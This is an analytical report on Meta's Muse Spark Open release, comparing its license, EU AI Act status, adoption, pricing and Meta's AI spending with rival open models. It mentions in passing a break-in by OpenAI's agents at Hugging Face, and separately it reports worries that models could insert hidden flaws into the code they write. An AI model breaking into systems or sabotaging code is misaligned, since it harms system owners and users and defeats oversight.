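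Lambert was right that Muse Spark Open is a version of Muse Spark 1.2. PyTorch, the software framework developers use to customize the model, confirmed this in the title of its release-day post, *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Meta gave the model extra safety training because it would run without the protections built into Meta's own services, according to Riley's *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (2026).

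Meta kept its August promise 66 days after making it. That's a good result for a company that never released the last big open model it promised, Llama 4 Behemoth. But the 71-day delay between the announcement and the release of the weights is new. With Llama 4, developers could download the weights the day Meta announced the models.

The delay matters more because Meta improves its models quickly. If Meta had waited the same 71 days with Muse Spark 1.3, it would have released the weights on about November 12, and developers would have had a considerably better open model before the end of the year. Safety training takes time, but Meta hasn't explained how much of the 71 days it needed for that and how much it chose to add so it could sell the model first.

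### The Llama license

Meta wrote its own license for Llama. The Llama 3.2 version gave anyone who accepted the terms a free, worldwide right to use, copy, change and distribute the model. People who passed it on or built a product with it had to include a copy of the license and prominently display "Built with Llama". They also had to follow Meta's acceptable use policy, which lists prohibited uses of the model.

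The best-known restriction required companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users to get a separate license, which Meta could refuse. Meta counted users in the month before it released each version, so a company that passed the limit later would keep its rights to the version it already had. Hardly any companies were that large, and most of those were Meta's direct competitors. A hosting company could build its whole business on Llama without coming near the limit.

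Meta loosened its rules on using Llama's outputs to train other models. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' legal terms, summarizes the Llama 3 license as forbidding people to use the model's outputs to improve a competing language model, which ruled out distillation into a rival's model. From Llama 3.1 onwards, Meta allowed people to train other models on the outputs, provided that any they distributed had a name beginning with "Llama".

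Llama 4's use policy, as copied in AboutCode's license database, withholds the rights to "multimodal" models, which handle images as well as text, from people who live in the European Union and companies based there. Scout and Maverick are both multimodal, so a startup in Paris couldn't build a product on them, although people in Paris could use one built by a startup in Boston. This exclusion seems inconsistent with Meta's reported aim of worldwide distribution. Lambert's list of restrictions in the Muse license doesn't include a similar one.

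### Apache 2.0 and Muse Glimmer

Apache 2.0 is a standard software license that thousands of projects use, so most companies' lawyers already know it. Anyone may use, change and sell the licensed work for any purpose, at any scale. People who distribute it must include the license, keep the existing copyright notices and mark the files they change. The license also covers any patents the contributors hold on the work, but anyone who sues over patents in the work loses that protection. The license places no conditions on what the work produces, and Meta can't revoke it for people who comply.

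*Optime-30B*, which arpecious published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, shows how little is required of people who reuse Muse Glimmer. Its page carries Muse Glimmer's model card, in which Meta describes the model's 30 billion parameters and its training by distillation from Muse Spark, but arpecious has given the model a different name. The later Llama licenses would have required the name of a modified version to start with "Llama".

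Muse Glimmer's license is about as permissive as a license can be, and businesses can sell products that use the model without legal objections from Meta. The license alone doesn't make the model open-source AI in the strict sense, but most businesses care more about the license.

### The Muse Model License

Muse Spark Open has a license Meta wrote for the Muse family. Meta describes it in one sentence of the release announcement, as having "limited commercial terms" that let many developers, though not necessarily all, use the model for free. However, Meta says it wants everyone to have the best models.

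Mixpeek, which sells search tools for developers, notes that access to the original files on Hugging Face is gated, so users have to meet Meta's conditions before downloading them. The license also applies to copies of the model. Unsloth published *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, a conversion into a format that suits smaller machines, with the Muse license attached.

The attribution clause resembles Llama's. Both Riley and Digital Matters' *Muse Spark Open* (2026) give the required label as "Built with Muse Spark Open", while Lambert shortens it to "Built with Muse". He says almost nobody followed Llama's similar rule. The label costs nothing, but a company selling an assistant under its own brand may not want to advertise that Meta supplied the model.

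The acceptable use terms are a bigger restriction, because Riley reports that they prohibit military and critical infrastructure uses. Llama's policy had similar bans, and Meta made an exception in 2024 so that American defense agencies could use Llama. Meta could do the same again, but an agency would then depend on Meta's permission, which is the kind of dependence open weights are supposed to end. The same agency could use Muse Glimmer without asking permission. Promoting an American alternative is in some tension with forbidding much of the American government from using it, though many people would think less of Meta without the ban.

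According to Digital Matters, Meta also says that the model isn't intended for anyone under 18. A company building a tutor for schoolchildren would have to check whether this is a binding rule or only advice.

The terms on outputs and derived models could cause the most trouble. Lambert reads the license as applying all its other conditions to whatever the model writes and to any model made from it. Suppose a company has Muse Spark Open write 100,000 sample answers to customers' questions, then trains a small model on them. The small model would contain none of Meta's weights, but on Lambert's reading the company might still have to label it, enforce Meta's use policy on its customers and count its revenue towards Meta's limit. He thinks it is legally unclear whether people can safely use Muse Spark Open this way at all.

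Such a rule is also hard to enforce. If the company posts the 100,000 answers online, a stranger could train a model on them without ever accepting Meta's terms. Muse Glimmer, which Meta made by distillation, does not have this problem because its Apache 2.0 license places no conditions on its outputs.

### The $20 million threshold

Riley and Lambert both report a revenue limit of $20 million, but they describe different rules. In Riley's account, a company needs a separate agreement if it sells the model as a hosted service and has had more than $20 million in gross revenue over 12 months. Developers who adapt the model or put it inside their own software pay nothing. Lambert puts the limit at $20 million a month, or $240 million a year, counting all the revenue of a company that deploys the model.

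Both writers paraphrase the clause, and Meta's announcement doesn't include a number, so counting how many accounts support each version can't resolve the disagreement. Riley's version is more precise about which companies the rule covers and how they should measure revenue. It also fits the purpose Lambert himself gives, to get a share of the money from companies that resell access to models, because that purpose doesn't require the rule to cover businesses that only use a model, such as a supermarket with a chatbot.

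The monthly figure has a precedent in Moonshot's 2025 license for Kimi K2, which required a label from any product with more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Meta may have borrowed that figure, or Lambert, who follows Chinese models closely, may have had it in mind when he summarized Meta's license. Riley's account seems somewhat more likely to be right, but neither summary is reliable enough for a company whose compliance depends on the difference.

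### Three companies that want to use Muse Spark Open

The disagreement matters a great deal to some companies and not at all to others. The table shows whether a startup, a bank and a hosting company each need a separate agreement with Meta, assuming all three follow the use policy and display the label where they have to.

| Company and use | Riley's account | Lambert's account |
|---|---|---|
| Startup with $3 million a year, selling a legal research app built on the model | No | No |
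| Bank with $10 billion a year, using the model only for its own staff | No | No |
| The same bank, offering its customers a chatbot built on the model | No | Yes |
| Hosting company with $15 million a year, selling access to the model | No | No |
| Hosting company with $100 million a year, selling access to the model | Yes | No |
| Hosting company with $600 million a year, selling access to the model | Yes | Yes |

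The startup is safe for now under both accounts. It should be careful if it later sells other companies direct access to its customized version of the model, because it would then look like a hosting company.

The bank can use the model internally, since Lambert agrees that the license permits internal research and applications. Its lawyers might still worry about the ban on critical infrastructure, because the US government counts financial services as a critical infrastructure sector. Llama's policy banned the *operation* of critical infrastructure and listed it among activities that could hurt people. If Meta means the same thing here, the bank could use the model to search old contracts but might not be allowed to run its payment system with it. The bank most needs to know which account of the license is correct for its customer chatbot.

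The terms for hosting companies matter most to Wang's case, because most customers will use a model this large through a host. Under Llama's license, hosts could compete freely on price. Under the Muse license, any host large enough to serve many customers probably needs a contract with Meta, and if Meta takes a share of the revenue, every host has to pass on that cost. Meta could also refuse to sign one. A customer who left OpenAI for Muse Spark Open could choose among several hosts, but Meta would have some power over all the large ones.

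This is still better than depending on a closed model, since the startup and the bank can both run Meta's model themselves if their hosts disappear. Meta also named seven hosts on release day, which suggests that it isn't refusing many.

Lambert expects many developers to ignore the license, which no court has tested, and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations. That is probably a fair prediction about startups, but large banks and hospitals have legal departments to prevent this sort of gamble. An unclear license therefore puts off the cautious organizations that have the most to gain from running a model privately. Lambert calls custom licenses an "unnecessary strategic risk" for laboratories trying to win back users. Meta could have used a standard license, as it did for Muse Glimmer, but it chose to give the more generous terms to the model that few people would pay much for.

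### The European Union's open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act gives a legal meaning to "open source", because it excuses some open models from part of the rules. Article 53 of the Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to do four things:

1. Keep technical documentation that regulators can ask for.
2. Give information about the model to companies that build on it.
3. Have a policy for complying with copyright law.
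4. Publish a summary of the content used for training.

The exemption removes the first two duties and leaves the last two. To qualify, a company must release the model under a free and open-source license that allows people to access, use, modify and distribute it. It must also publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use. As Constantin explains, the exemption doesn't apply to models the Act classifies as carrying systemic risk.

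The European Commission published guidelines in July 2025 on which licenses count as open source. A license may require attribution and include proportionate safety restrictions. It doesn't count if it allows only noncommercial use, imposes extra conditions above a certain number of users, or requires a separate commercial license for particular uses.

Llama 4's 700-million-user limit is enough to make it fail, and it also denied rights to Europeans. Muse Spark Open fails too, because Riley and Lambert, though their accounts differ, both describe a commercial use that requires a separate license. Muse Glimmer's Apache license passes.

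The systemic risk test depends mainly on how much computation went into a model. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six operations for each active parameter and each token of training text:

- **Muse Spark Open** has 42 billion active parameters, so each token takes about 252 billion operations. It would cross the line at about 40 trillion tokens. Meta used more than 30 trillion for Llama 4, and the Act also counts later stages such as fine-tuning, so Muse Spark Open probably crosses it.
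- **Llama 4 Maverick** has 17 billion active parameters. At 30 trillion tokens, it would have used about 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the limit.
- **Muse Glimmer** has 30 billion parameters and would need about 55 trillion tokens, which is a lot for such a small model. But the Act also counts the computation used to generate artificial training data, and Meta trained Muse Glimmer on the outputs of a larger model.

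Muse Glimmer is therefore the only one of the three that probably qualifies. Muse Spark Open most likely fails on two counts, so switching it to Apache 2.0 wouldn't be enough to make it qualify. A provider of a model with systemic risk also has to assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whatever the license.

Losing the exemption makes little difference to Meta, because it has to do the same paperwork for its closed models. It has already prepared a public summary of the training content for Muse Spark, which is closed. The summary lists publicly shared posts from Instagram and Facebook, commercially licensed material and "a range of publicly available datasets" (Meta, 2026). European law thus makes Meta disclose something about its data whether or not it opens the weights, but a description this general wouldn't help anyone build an equivalent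 model.

European developers lose even less, because these duties fall on Meta. They can use Muse Spark Open whether or not Meta qualifies for the exemption. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer who modifies the model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computation that went into the original. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a tiny fraction of that.

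## How open models could win developers and enterprises

Meta has won developers with free weights before. In August 2024, Llama was the starting point for 44% of new models derived from the leading open-weight families, according to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026). By February 2026, Llama's share had fallen to 11%, and Alibaba's Qwen family had 69%. Free weights attract users quickly, but whether those users stay depends on how much work they have put into one model.

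### From a free trial to an expensive move

Trying an open model costs almost nothing. A developer can download a small one or rent a large one from a host. Many hosts accept requests in the same format as OpenAI's API, so developers can usually switch a program to a new model, and later away from it, with a small change to the program's settings. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) tested a new Moonshot model the day it reached the company's API, using a general tool that works with any service compatible with OpenAI's format.

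Fine-tuning a model makes it more expensive for a company to switch to another, because it can reuse its training examples but has to pay for the training again. PyTorch offers software for two kinds of training on Muse Spark Open. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers, and in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success.

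PyTorch also says that Muse Spark Open shares its base model with Muse Spark 1.3, the stronger version that Meta kept closed. Much of the difference between the two must therefore come from later training, so a skilled company could try to close some of the gap by training the open model further.

Companies also invest in the software around the model, often called a harness. It gives the model its tools, controls what information the model receives and checks its output. Engineers adjust the harness to one model's behavior, such as how it reports an error or when it stops attempting a task. Switching to another model means redoing that work, which could break a feature that customers rely on.

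These costs tie a company to a model but not to the model's developer, as long as the license lets competing hosts offer it. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their old level, according to Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026). A company that had built a product on DeepSeek's weights could look for a cheaper host without changing the product.

Open models also benefit their makers. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US government commission on China, describes a cycle in which wide adoption of Chinese open models leads to improvements, which bring more adoption.

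### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

Cursor, the coding-tool company Gizmodo used as an example in April, went through these steps with a Chinese model. It had more than a million daily users in March 2026, according to the investor Tunguz, and it depended on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell competing coding tools. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) called having its own model a strategic necessity for Cursor. Both suppliers offered cheap flat-rate plans, which left Cursor little room to set its prices. A counterweight is supposed to limit this kind of power over customers.

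*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes how Cursor took the open weights of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and continued pretraining them on a large collection of code. Cursor then applied reinforcement learning in a simulated harness, so that the model trained on the sort of work it would do for customers.

About a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into Moonshot's base model and the rest into Cursor's own training, a Cursor vice president said in eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor therefore used roughly three times as much computation as the base had taken. The free weights saved it only about a quarter of the total computation, though they also spared it the research needed to design and pretrain a large model. The ratio also gives some idea of how much training Cursor would have to redo if it switched to a different base.

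Composer 2 cost $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, a tenth of the price of Claude Opus 4.6. It scored 61.3 on Cursor's own coding test, against 58.2 for Opus 4.6 and 63.9 for GPT-5.4. Data Phoenix reports that on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an outside test, Composer 2 scored 61.7, ahead of Opus 4.6 at 58.0 but far behind GPT-5.4 at 75.1.

Cursor's launch post didn't mention Kimi. Within hours a developer found the name in an identifier that Cursor's API returned, and a Cursor co-founder conceded that the company should have disclosed it. According to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*, Moonshot said Cursor had authorization through a commercial partnership arranged by Fireworks AI, one of the hosts that now offer Muse Spark Open.

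Tunguz says Cursor picked a Chinese model because the leading Chinese open models were newer, averaging seven weeks old compared with eight months for the leading American ones. Llama 4 was eleven months old. Meta had nothing newer to offer Cursor in March, and Muse Spark Open came out seven months too late for Composer 2.

Cursor's next version, Composer 2.5, started from the same Kimi weights, as one would expect if switching models is expensive. But Cursor has also announced that it is training its next model with SpaceX's AI division, and its product is now called Grok Build. If that model starts from SpaceX's own weights, Moonshot will have lost its best-known American user after two releases. A company that can do three quarters of the training itself has the resources to switch, while a firm with two engineers and one fine-tuned model is more likely to stay.

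### What a task costs

List prices from 2026 allow a rough comparison. The table prices a coding task in which an agent reads 500,000 tokens and writes 20,000.

| Model | Weights | Price per million tokens, input / output | Cost of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | Closed, derived from Kimi K2.5 | $0.50 / $2.50 | $0.30 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, standard tier | Closed | $1.25 / $4.25 | $0.71 |
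| Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot | Open since November 4 | $2 / $10 | $1.20 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Closed | $2 / $10 | $1.20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | $4 / $20 | $2.40 |

The calculation assumes that every model uses the same number of tokens. If Kimi K3.1 Pro used twice as many as Opus 5.5, the two would cost the same. The calculation also leaves out the discounts that many providers give for repeated input, which can cut an agent's bill considerably.

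With those caveats, Kimi K3.1 Pro looked like a bargain in October, when it was half the price of Opus 5.5 and scored 55 to Opus's 58 on the Artificial Analysis index. It looks like less of a bargain next to OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which has the same token prices as Kimi and scored 55 to Kimi's 46 on the harder version of the index released a few days later. A company that cared only about price and test scores would choose Sol. Competition from open models may be one reason OpenAI charges so little for it. If so, open models act as a counterweight even for customers who never use them.

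Savings are larger on easier work. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of Hugging Face's fall report, says that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu, beat Claude Fable 5 in a test of designing a web page in one attempt. GLM-5.2's output price was $4.40 per million tokens, compared with $50 for Claude Fable 5. The test covers only one narrow task, but so do many business uses. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from Lambert's newsletter, predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive automation.

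Companies have started to divide their AI work between expensive and cheap models. According to 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, the bank UBS found in June that about 60% of enterprises were limiting their AI spending in some way. A common method is routing, in which software sends only the hard problems to the expensive model. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase switched to Chinese models to cut costs, according to China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in U.S. Despite Challenges* (2026). Routing lets an open model handle much of a company's traffic while OpenAI or Anthropic keeps the work the company values most.

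### How many people use open models

By March 2026, the Chinese models that Lambert and Brand track had 1.15 billion downloads, and the American ones had 723 million. Qwen accounted for 942 million of the Chinese downloads and Llama for 476 million of the American ones. In August, *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) put the Chinese share of all downloads from Hugging Face at 41%. Luong counted more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen in March, and by the end of November there were more than 170,000.

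Download counts are a poor measure of use. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, so an automatic test that fetches a small model each night adds 365 downloads a year, while a bank that copies a large model once and runs it all year adds one. Models with under a billion parameters account for 83% of downloads where the size is known, and those above 100 billion for 1%, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026). Total downloads are therefore a very weak guide to demand for a model as large as Muse Spark Open.

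Token counts are closer to actual use. OpenRouter, which routes requests to hundreds of models, publishes weekly rankings. From August 3 to 9, Chinese models handled 34.25 trillion tokens there and American ones 9.17 trillion, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026). Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, but Mozilla's figures also show Chinese models leading. Eight of OpenRouter's ten busiest models in August had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese.

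OpenRouter is a small part of the market, though, and it attracts people who like to shop around. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that Fireworks AI alone handled more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August, about as much as OpenRouter's Chinese and American models combined handled in a week. At Vercel, which runs websites and apps for developers, nearly a third of AI requests went to open models in June.

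Llama's decline fits the idea that developers become less attached to a model they rent than to one they fine-tune. On OpenRouter, where developers rent models, Llama had 37.4% of the tokens processed by the leading open models in January 2025, but by August it had dropped out of the monthly top ten. People went on fine-tuning it, and it was still the base for about a tenth of new derived models into 2026, despite hardly any new releases.

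Businesses try open models more often than they use them in production. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones, with half using both, but open models reached production 12 percentage points less often. Asked about obstacles, 27% of developers named the cost of computing, 26% security, privacy or compliance, and 23% the difficulty of deployment. Only 17% said the models weren't good enough. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, so it has a reason to play down the models' weaknesses, but the result is believable. Closed services come with security certificates and privacy terms that a company using open weights has to arrange for itself or get from a host.

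The seven hosts Meta named on release day might remove most of these obstacles by selling Muse Spark Open with the paperwork a hospital or bank expects. Better weights from Meta wouldn't remove most of them.

### Whether buyers prefer American models

Wang's reported case assumes that developers want an American option. *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* (Willison, 2025) quotes Lambert, who wrote in May 2025 that people "vastly underestimate" how many companies can't use Qwen and DeepSeek because they come from China. Some of these companies planned to run the model on their own machines and understood that weights alone can't send anything back to their maker, but they worried that the model might add hidden flaws to the code it wrote. Nobody can rule that out by looking at the weights, especially when the training data is secret.

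Strictly, the same is true of Meta's weights, since Meta describes its training data only in general terms. The advantage of an American model is mostly legal and practical. A buyer can sue Meta in an American court, and the buyer's lawyers don't have to justify a Chinese supplier to a regulator or a government customer. But Meta's license reportedly excludes some of the buyers likely to have the strictest rules on origin, such as defense agencies.

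Rules about origin are also difficult to apply. A company that banned Chinese models could have used Composer 2 without realizing its origin. Hugging Face found that most open models above 100 billion parameters released by American organizations in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations or conversions of Chinese ones. Zuckerberg rightly cites Hugging Face's repair work after the break-in by OpenAI's agents as evidence for open models, but the American company used a Chinese model to investigate the break-in, according to Stan.

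Lambert claimed in October 2026 that Western open models get "astonishingly more adoption" than Chinese models of the same performance and size. The supporting data comes from a measure he and Brand developed. It divides a model's downloads a given number of days after release by those of the tenth most popular model of similar size at the same age.

| Model | Country | Parameters | After 7 days | Later |
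|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | US | 100–250 billion | 19.2 | 20.3 after 180 days |
| Nemotron 3 Super (Nvidia) | US | 100–250 billion | 17.0 | 11.0 after 60 days |
| Qwen3.5-122B (Alibaba) | China | 100–250 billion | 7.4 | 6.7 after 60 days |
| MiniMax M2.1 | China | 100–250 billion | 4.2 | 0.8 after 90 days |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu) | China | Over 250 billion | 5.9 | 7.4 after 90 days |
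| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | China | Over 250 billion | 1.6 | 9.6 after 90 days |

The two American models between 100 and 250 billion parameters did much better than the others in that range, which supports Lambert's claim. OpenAI's two open models together had about as many monthly downloads at the end of 2025 as all of DeepSeek's models combined, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*. But testing his claim requires adjusting for performance, and the measure adjusts only for size and age. It also can't show whether the models did better because they are American or because their makers are famous. OpenAI makes the best-known chatbot in the world, and Nvidia makes the chips that most of these models run on.

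The evidence is weaker for larger models, which include Muse Spark Open. DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-4.7 stayed below 1 in the months after their release. Lambert and Brand contrast them with gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron 3 Super, and suggest that American models are relatively popular even long after release. Yet DeepSeek V3.2 had 16 million downloads by late May 2026, the fourth most of any model over 250 billion parameters. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B ranked second in that group with 20.6 million, but its Llama 4 Maverick, also American, wasn't in the top ten. Being American seems to help a model that developers already think is good.

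### Muse Spark Open against its rivals

Meta calls Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model to date, a comparison that excludes Chinese models. Lambert places it above GLM-5.2, near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and behind both GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Those last two came out in August and July, two or three months before Meta's release. Kimi K3 also led on the version of the Artificial Analysis index in use that summer, scoring 57 to the closed Muse Spark 1.2's 54. Safety training probably lowered the open version's score by a point.

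Alibaba keeps its strongest Qwen models closed and competes for developers with smaller, open ones. Its open Qwen3.8-27B, released in August, became popular faster than any earlier model on Hugging Face. With 27 billion parameters, it competes more with Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion, than with Muse Spark Open.

The release still mattered a great deal to anyone who won't use Chinese models. According to Lambert, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one without Muse Spark Open and Beam (the first model from the American startup Reflection). He estimates that the two releases cut the gap between the best American and Chinese models roughly in half. Companies that ban Chinese models went from having no serious open option to having one that he considers "good enough" for a lot of agent work.

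Muse Spark Open is also easier to run than the strongest Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) gives that model's size as 3 trillion parameters. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3.1 Pro would need about six of the desktop computers Meta describes, while Muse Spark Open needs two. A hospital that wants to keep the model in its own building could care more about this difference than about a few points on an index.

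### How far behind open models were in December

Meta led American open models for 47 days. On December 1, Amazon released the weights of Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active, and scores higher than Meta's model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares Ergo with the best Chinese model and the leading closed models. Raschka takes an open model's score and finds the first day a publicly available closed model matched or beat it, using a version of the Artificial Analysis scores designed for comparisons over time.

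On December 3, the best Chinese open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, and the best American one, Ergo, scored 323. The closed models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 had reached those scores 93 and 177 days earlier, respectively. The overall leader, the closed model Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

Raschka's dates imply that a closed model had been ahead of Muse Spark Open for at least 128 days when Meta released its weights on October 15, though his text doesn't give a lag. Muse Spark Open scores below Ergo, and Claude Fable 5 had reached Ergo's level by June 9. The comparable figures were 95 days for Kimi K3 and 71 for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's flagship open model in 2024. By this measure, Meta's open models were further behind the frontier in 2026 than two years earlier.

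Other estimates of the gap for the best open models are close to Raschka's. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, and Hugging Face's fall report gives two to five months. All of these estimates compare public models, and the closed laboratories may have reached the same level earlier in private.

No figures on the uptake of Muse Spark Open appear to have come out in its first seven weeks. Chinese models took most of the places on the list of most popular open models in Hugging Face's fall report, published at the end of November. Seven weeks is too short to judge a model that companies have to test, tune and build around, but Moonshot and Amazon both released better models in that time.

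### The dispute over distillation

American officials attribute some of the Chinese companies' success to distillation. In July 2026 the Trump administration accused Moonshot of using covert methods to develop Kimi K3, according to China Money Network. The Next Web reported that in September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale.

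A developer distills a closed model by sending it a huge number of questions through its API and training another model on the answers. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict this in their terms when the aim is to build a competitor. They pay for the research and training, and a company that copies the results can sell something similar for much less. The dispute is about distilling someone else's model without permission. Distillation itself is an ordinary technique, which Meta used for Muse Glimmer, and no law forbids it as such.

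Zuckerberg has defended distillation, which spreads abilities from a few expensive models to many cheap ones. This fits his argument for distributing power, and it also suits Meta, which spent most of 2026 behind the leaders. His position is harder to reconcile with the Muse Model License if Lambert is right that the license's conditions also cover other models trained on Muse Spark Open's outputs.

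People disagree about how much distillation has helped narrow the gap with Chinese models. One unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The lag of a few months fits both accounts, because a developer who distills a model has to wait until it is public, and one who learns from published research still needs months for training.

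If the United States managed to stop distillation, Chinese open models would probably fall further behind, and OpenAI and Anthropic would feel less pressure on their prices. Meta would then matter more as an open supplier. But its own releases would be the easiest models to distill. Anyone who holds the weights can see the probability the model assigns to every possible next token, while an API usually returns only the text. Meta also couldn't cut off a Beijing laboratory running Muse Spark Open on its own machines. For now that hardly matters, because the best Chinese laboratories would be learning from a model weaker than their own. It would matter much more if Meta opened a model strong enough to be a counterweight to OpenAI and Anthropic.

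## The $600 billion plan and whether open models help to pay for it

The fifth premise of Wang's case is that opening a model benefits Meta enough to justify the cost. Meta spends little to prepare a trained model for release, but an enormous amount to build the data centers and train the model. Reporters often put the total cost to Meta at $600 billion, though they disagree about what that covers.

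### Where the figure came from

Mark Zuckerberg told President Trump at a White House dinner in September 2025 that Meta would invest "at least $600 billion" in the United States over the next several years, according to w.media's *Meta to invest over US$ 600 billion in AI data centers* (2025). Engadget's *Meta says it will invest $600 billion in the US* reports that an open microphone picked up Zuckerberg saying that evening that he "wasn't sure" about the figure.

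Two months later, Meta (2025) committed to spending more than $600 billion in the United States by 2028 on AI technology, infrastructure and "workforce expansion". On a campaign page, Meta calls the same sum an investment in "American infrastructure and jobs" and doesn't mention AI in that sentence. Engadget said the announcement gave few specifics.

Press accounts described the pledge more narrowly, and some gave it a shorter timeline. The w.media headline assigned all the money to AI data centers. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) said Meta planned to spend "another $600 billion in the next two years", on top of what it had already spent. Hutchinson said the money would go to AI-related infrastructure projects, and MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026) described a three-year plan to spend it on developing superintelligence. Gizmodo's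 April article on Wang's open models described it as planned AI spending.

The yearly rate depends on the period used. From the beginning of 2025 to the end of 2028, $600 billion is $150 billion a year. If the period starts in 2026 instead, the rate is $200 billion a year, and over the two years given in Fortune, it is $300 billion a year.

How much Meta's spending must grow to meet the pledge depends even more on what the company counts. In October it expected about $177 billion of expenses in 2026 and about $140 billion of capital expenditure, which is spending on lasting assets such as buildings and chips. The expenses include roughly $26 billion of depreciation, the accounting charge that spreads the cost of an asset over the years a company uses it. Subtracting depreciation, to avoid counting equipment twice, leaves total spending of about $290 billion worldwide. If two thirds of that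 went to the United States, Meta would already be spending about $194 billion a year there. The pledge therefore requires hardly any growth if it covers all spending, including salaries, but a great deal if it covers only data centers.

### What Meta has spent

Meta's capital expenditure was $72.2 billion in 2025. In January 2026 the company forecast $115 billion to $135 billion for the year, and in April it raised the forecast to $125 billion to $145 billion. It raised the bottom of the range to $130 billion in July and $135 billion in October, but left the top unchanged.

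The table combines the second-quarter results from Meta (2026) with the October figures from *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Free cash flow is the cash left from a company's operations after capital expenditure.

| Quarter | Cash from operations | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter, 2025 | $30.0 billion | $19.4 billion | $10.6 billion |
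| First quarter, 2026 | $32.2 billion | $19.8 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Second quarter, 2026 | $31.9 billion | $31.1 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Third quarter, 2026 | $32.8 billion | $34.9 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Meta's operating cash flow stayed about the same between the first and third quarters of 2026, while its capital expenditure rose by about 75%. According to now財經's *Meta未來支出承諾激增至8250億美元 股價瀉逾7%*, free cash flow turned negative for the first time in the 14 years since Meta listed its shares.

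The forecast implies a much larger deficit in the last quarter. Meta had spent about $86 billion by the end of September, so reaching even $135 billion would take another $49 billion in three months, and reaching $145 billion would take $59 billion. If the holiday season lifted cash from operations to $40 billion, Meta would still fall at least $9 billion short.

Spending at that pace for a full year would total $197 billion to $237 billion. The narrow version of the pledge needs about the same, since Meta would have to spend another $388 billion in 2027 and 2028, or $194 billion a year, if all its capital expenditure from 2025 and 2026 counts. Meta has given no target for 2027, but EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026) reports that the company said investment would stay high after 2026.

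### Debt and long-term commitments

Meta borrowed $24.9 billion in long-term debt in the second quarter, which raised its total long-term debt from $58.7 billion at the end of 2025 to $83.7 billion in June. It bought back no shares in the first half of 2026, after spending $22.9 billion on buybacks in the first half of 2025. In October it announced a new class of non-voting stock, which would let it raise cash without weakening Zuckerberg's control, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026).

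Its commitments are about ten times its debt. 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026) puts them at about $825 billion in October, up from about $700 billion in July. They have three parts:

- **$454.5 billion** in contracts that Meta can't cancel, for things like cloud computing, electricity and the manufacture of smart glasses.
- **$355.7 billion** in leases on data centers and energy facilities that have yet to begin. The last of them starts in 2036.
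- **Up to $14.7 billion** of cloud computing over five years. InternetUA's *Meta готується витратити рекордні $825 млрд на інфраструктуру штучного інтелекту* (2026) adds that this could shrink if the supplier sells unused capacity to other customers.

The $825 billion is hard to compare with the $600 billion because it covers many more years, isn't limited to the United States, and leaves out chips that Meta has already bought. But the contracted payments would make it hard for Meta to change course. About $121 billion of them fall due in 2027, up from the $82 billion that Meta had reported for that year three months earlier.

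Meta also has large legal bills to pay from the same cash that funds its AI budget. *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026) describes a settlement of up to $18.59 billion over harm to teenagers and a separate $25 billion privacy penalty in New Mexico. Meta plans to appeal the penalty, which carries 15% interest, or $3.75 billion a year. In October, Meta raised its forecast of 2026 expenses by $10 billion because it had booked a $9.9 billion charge for the settlement.

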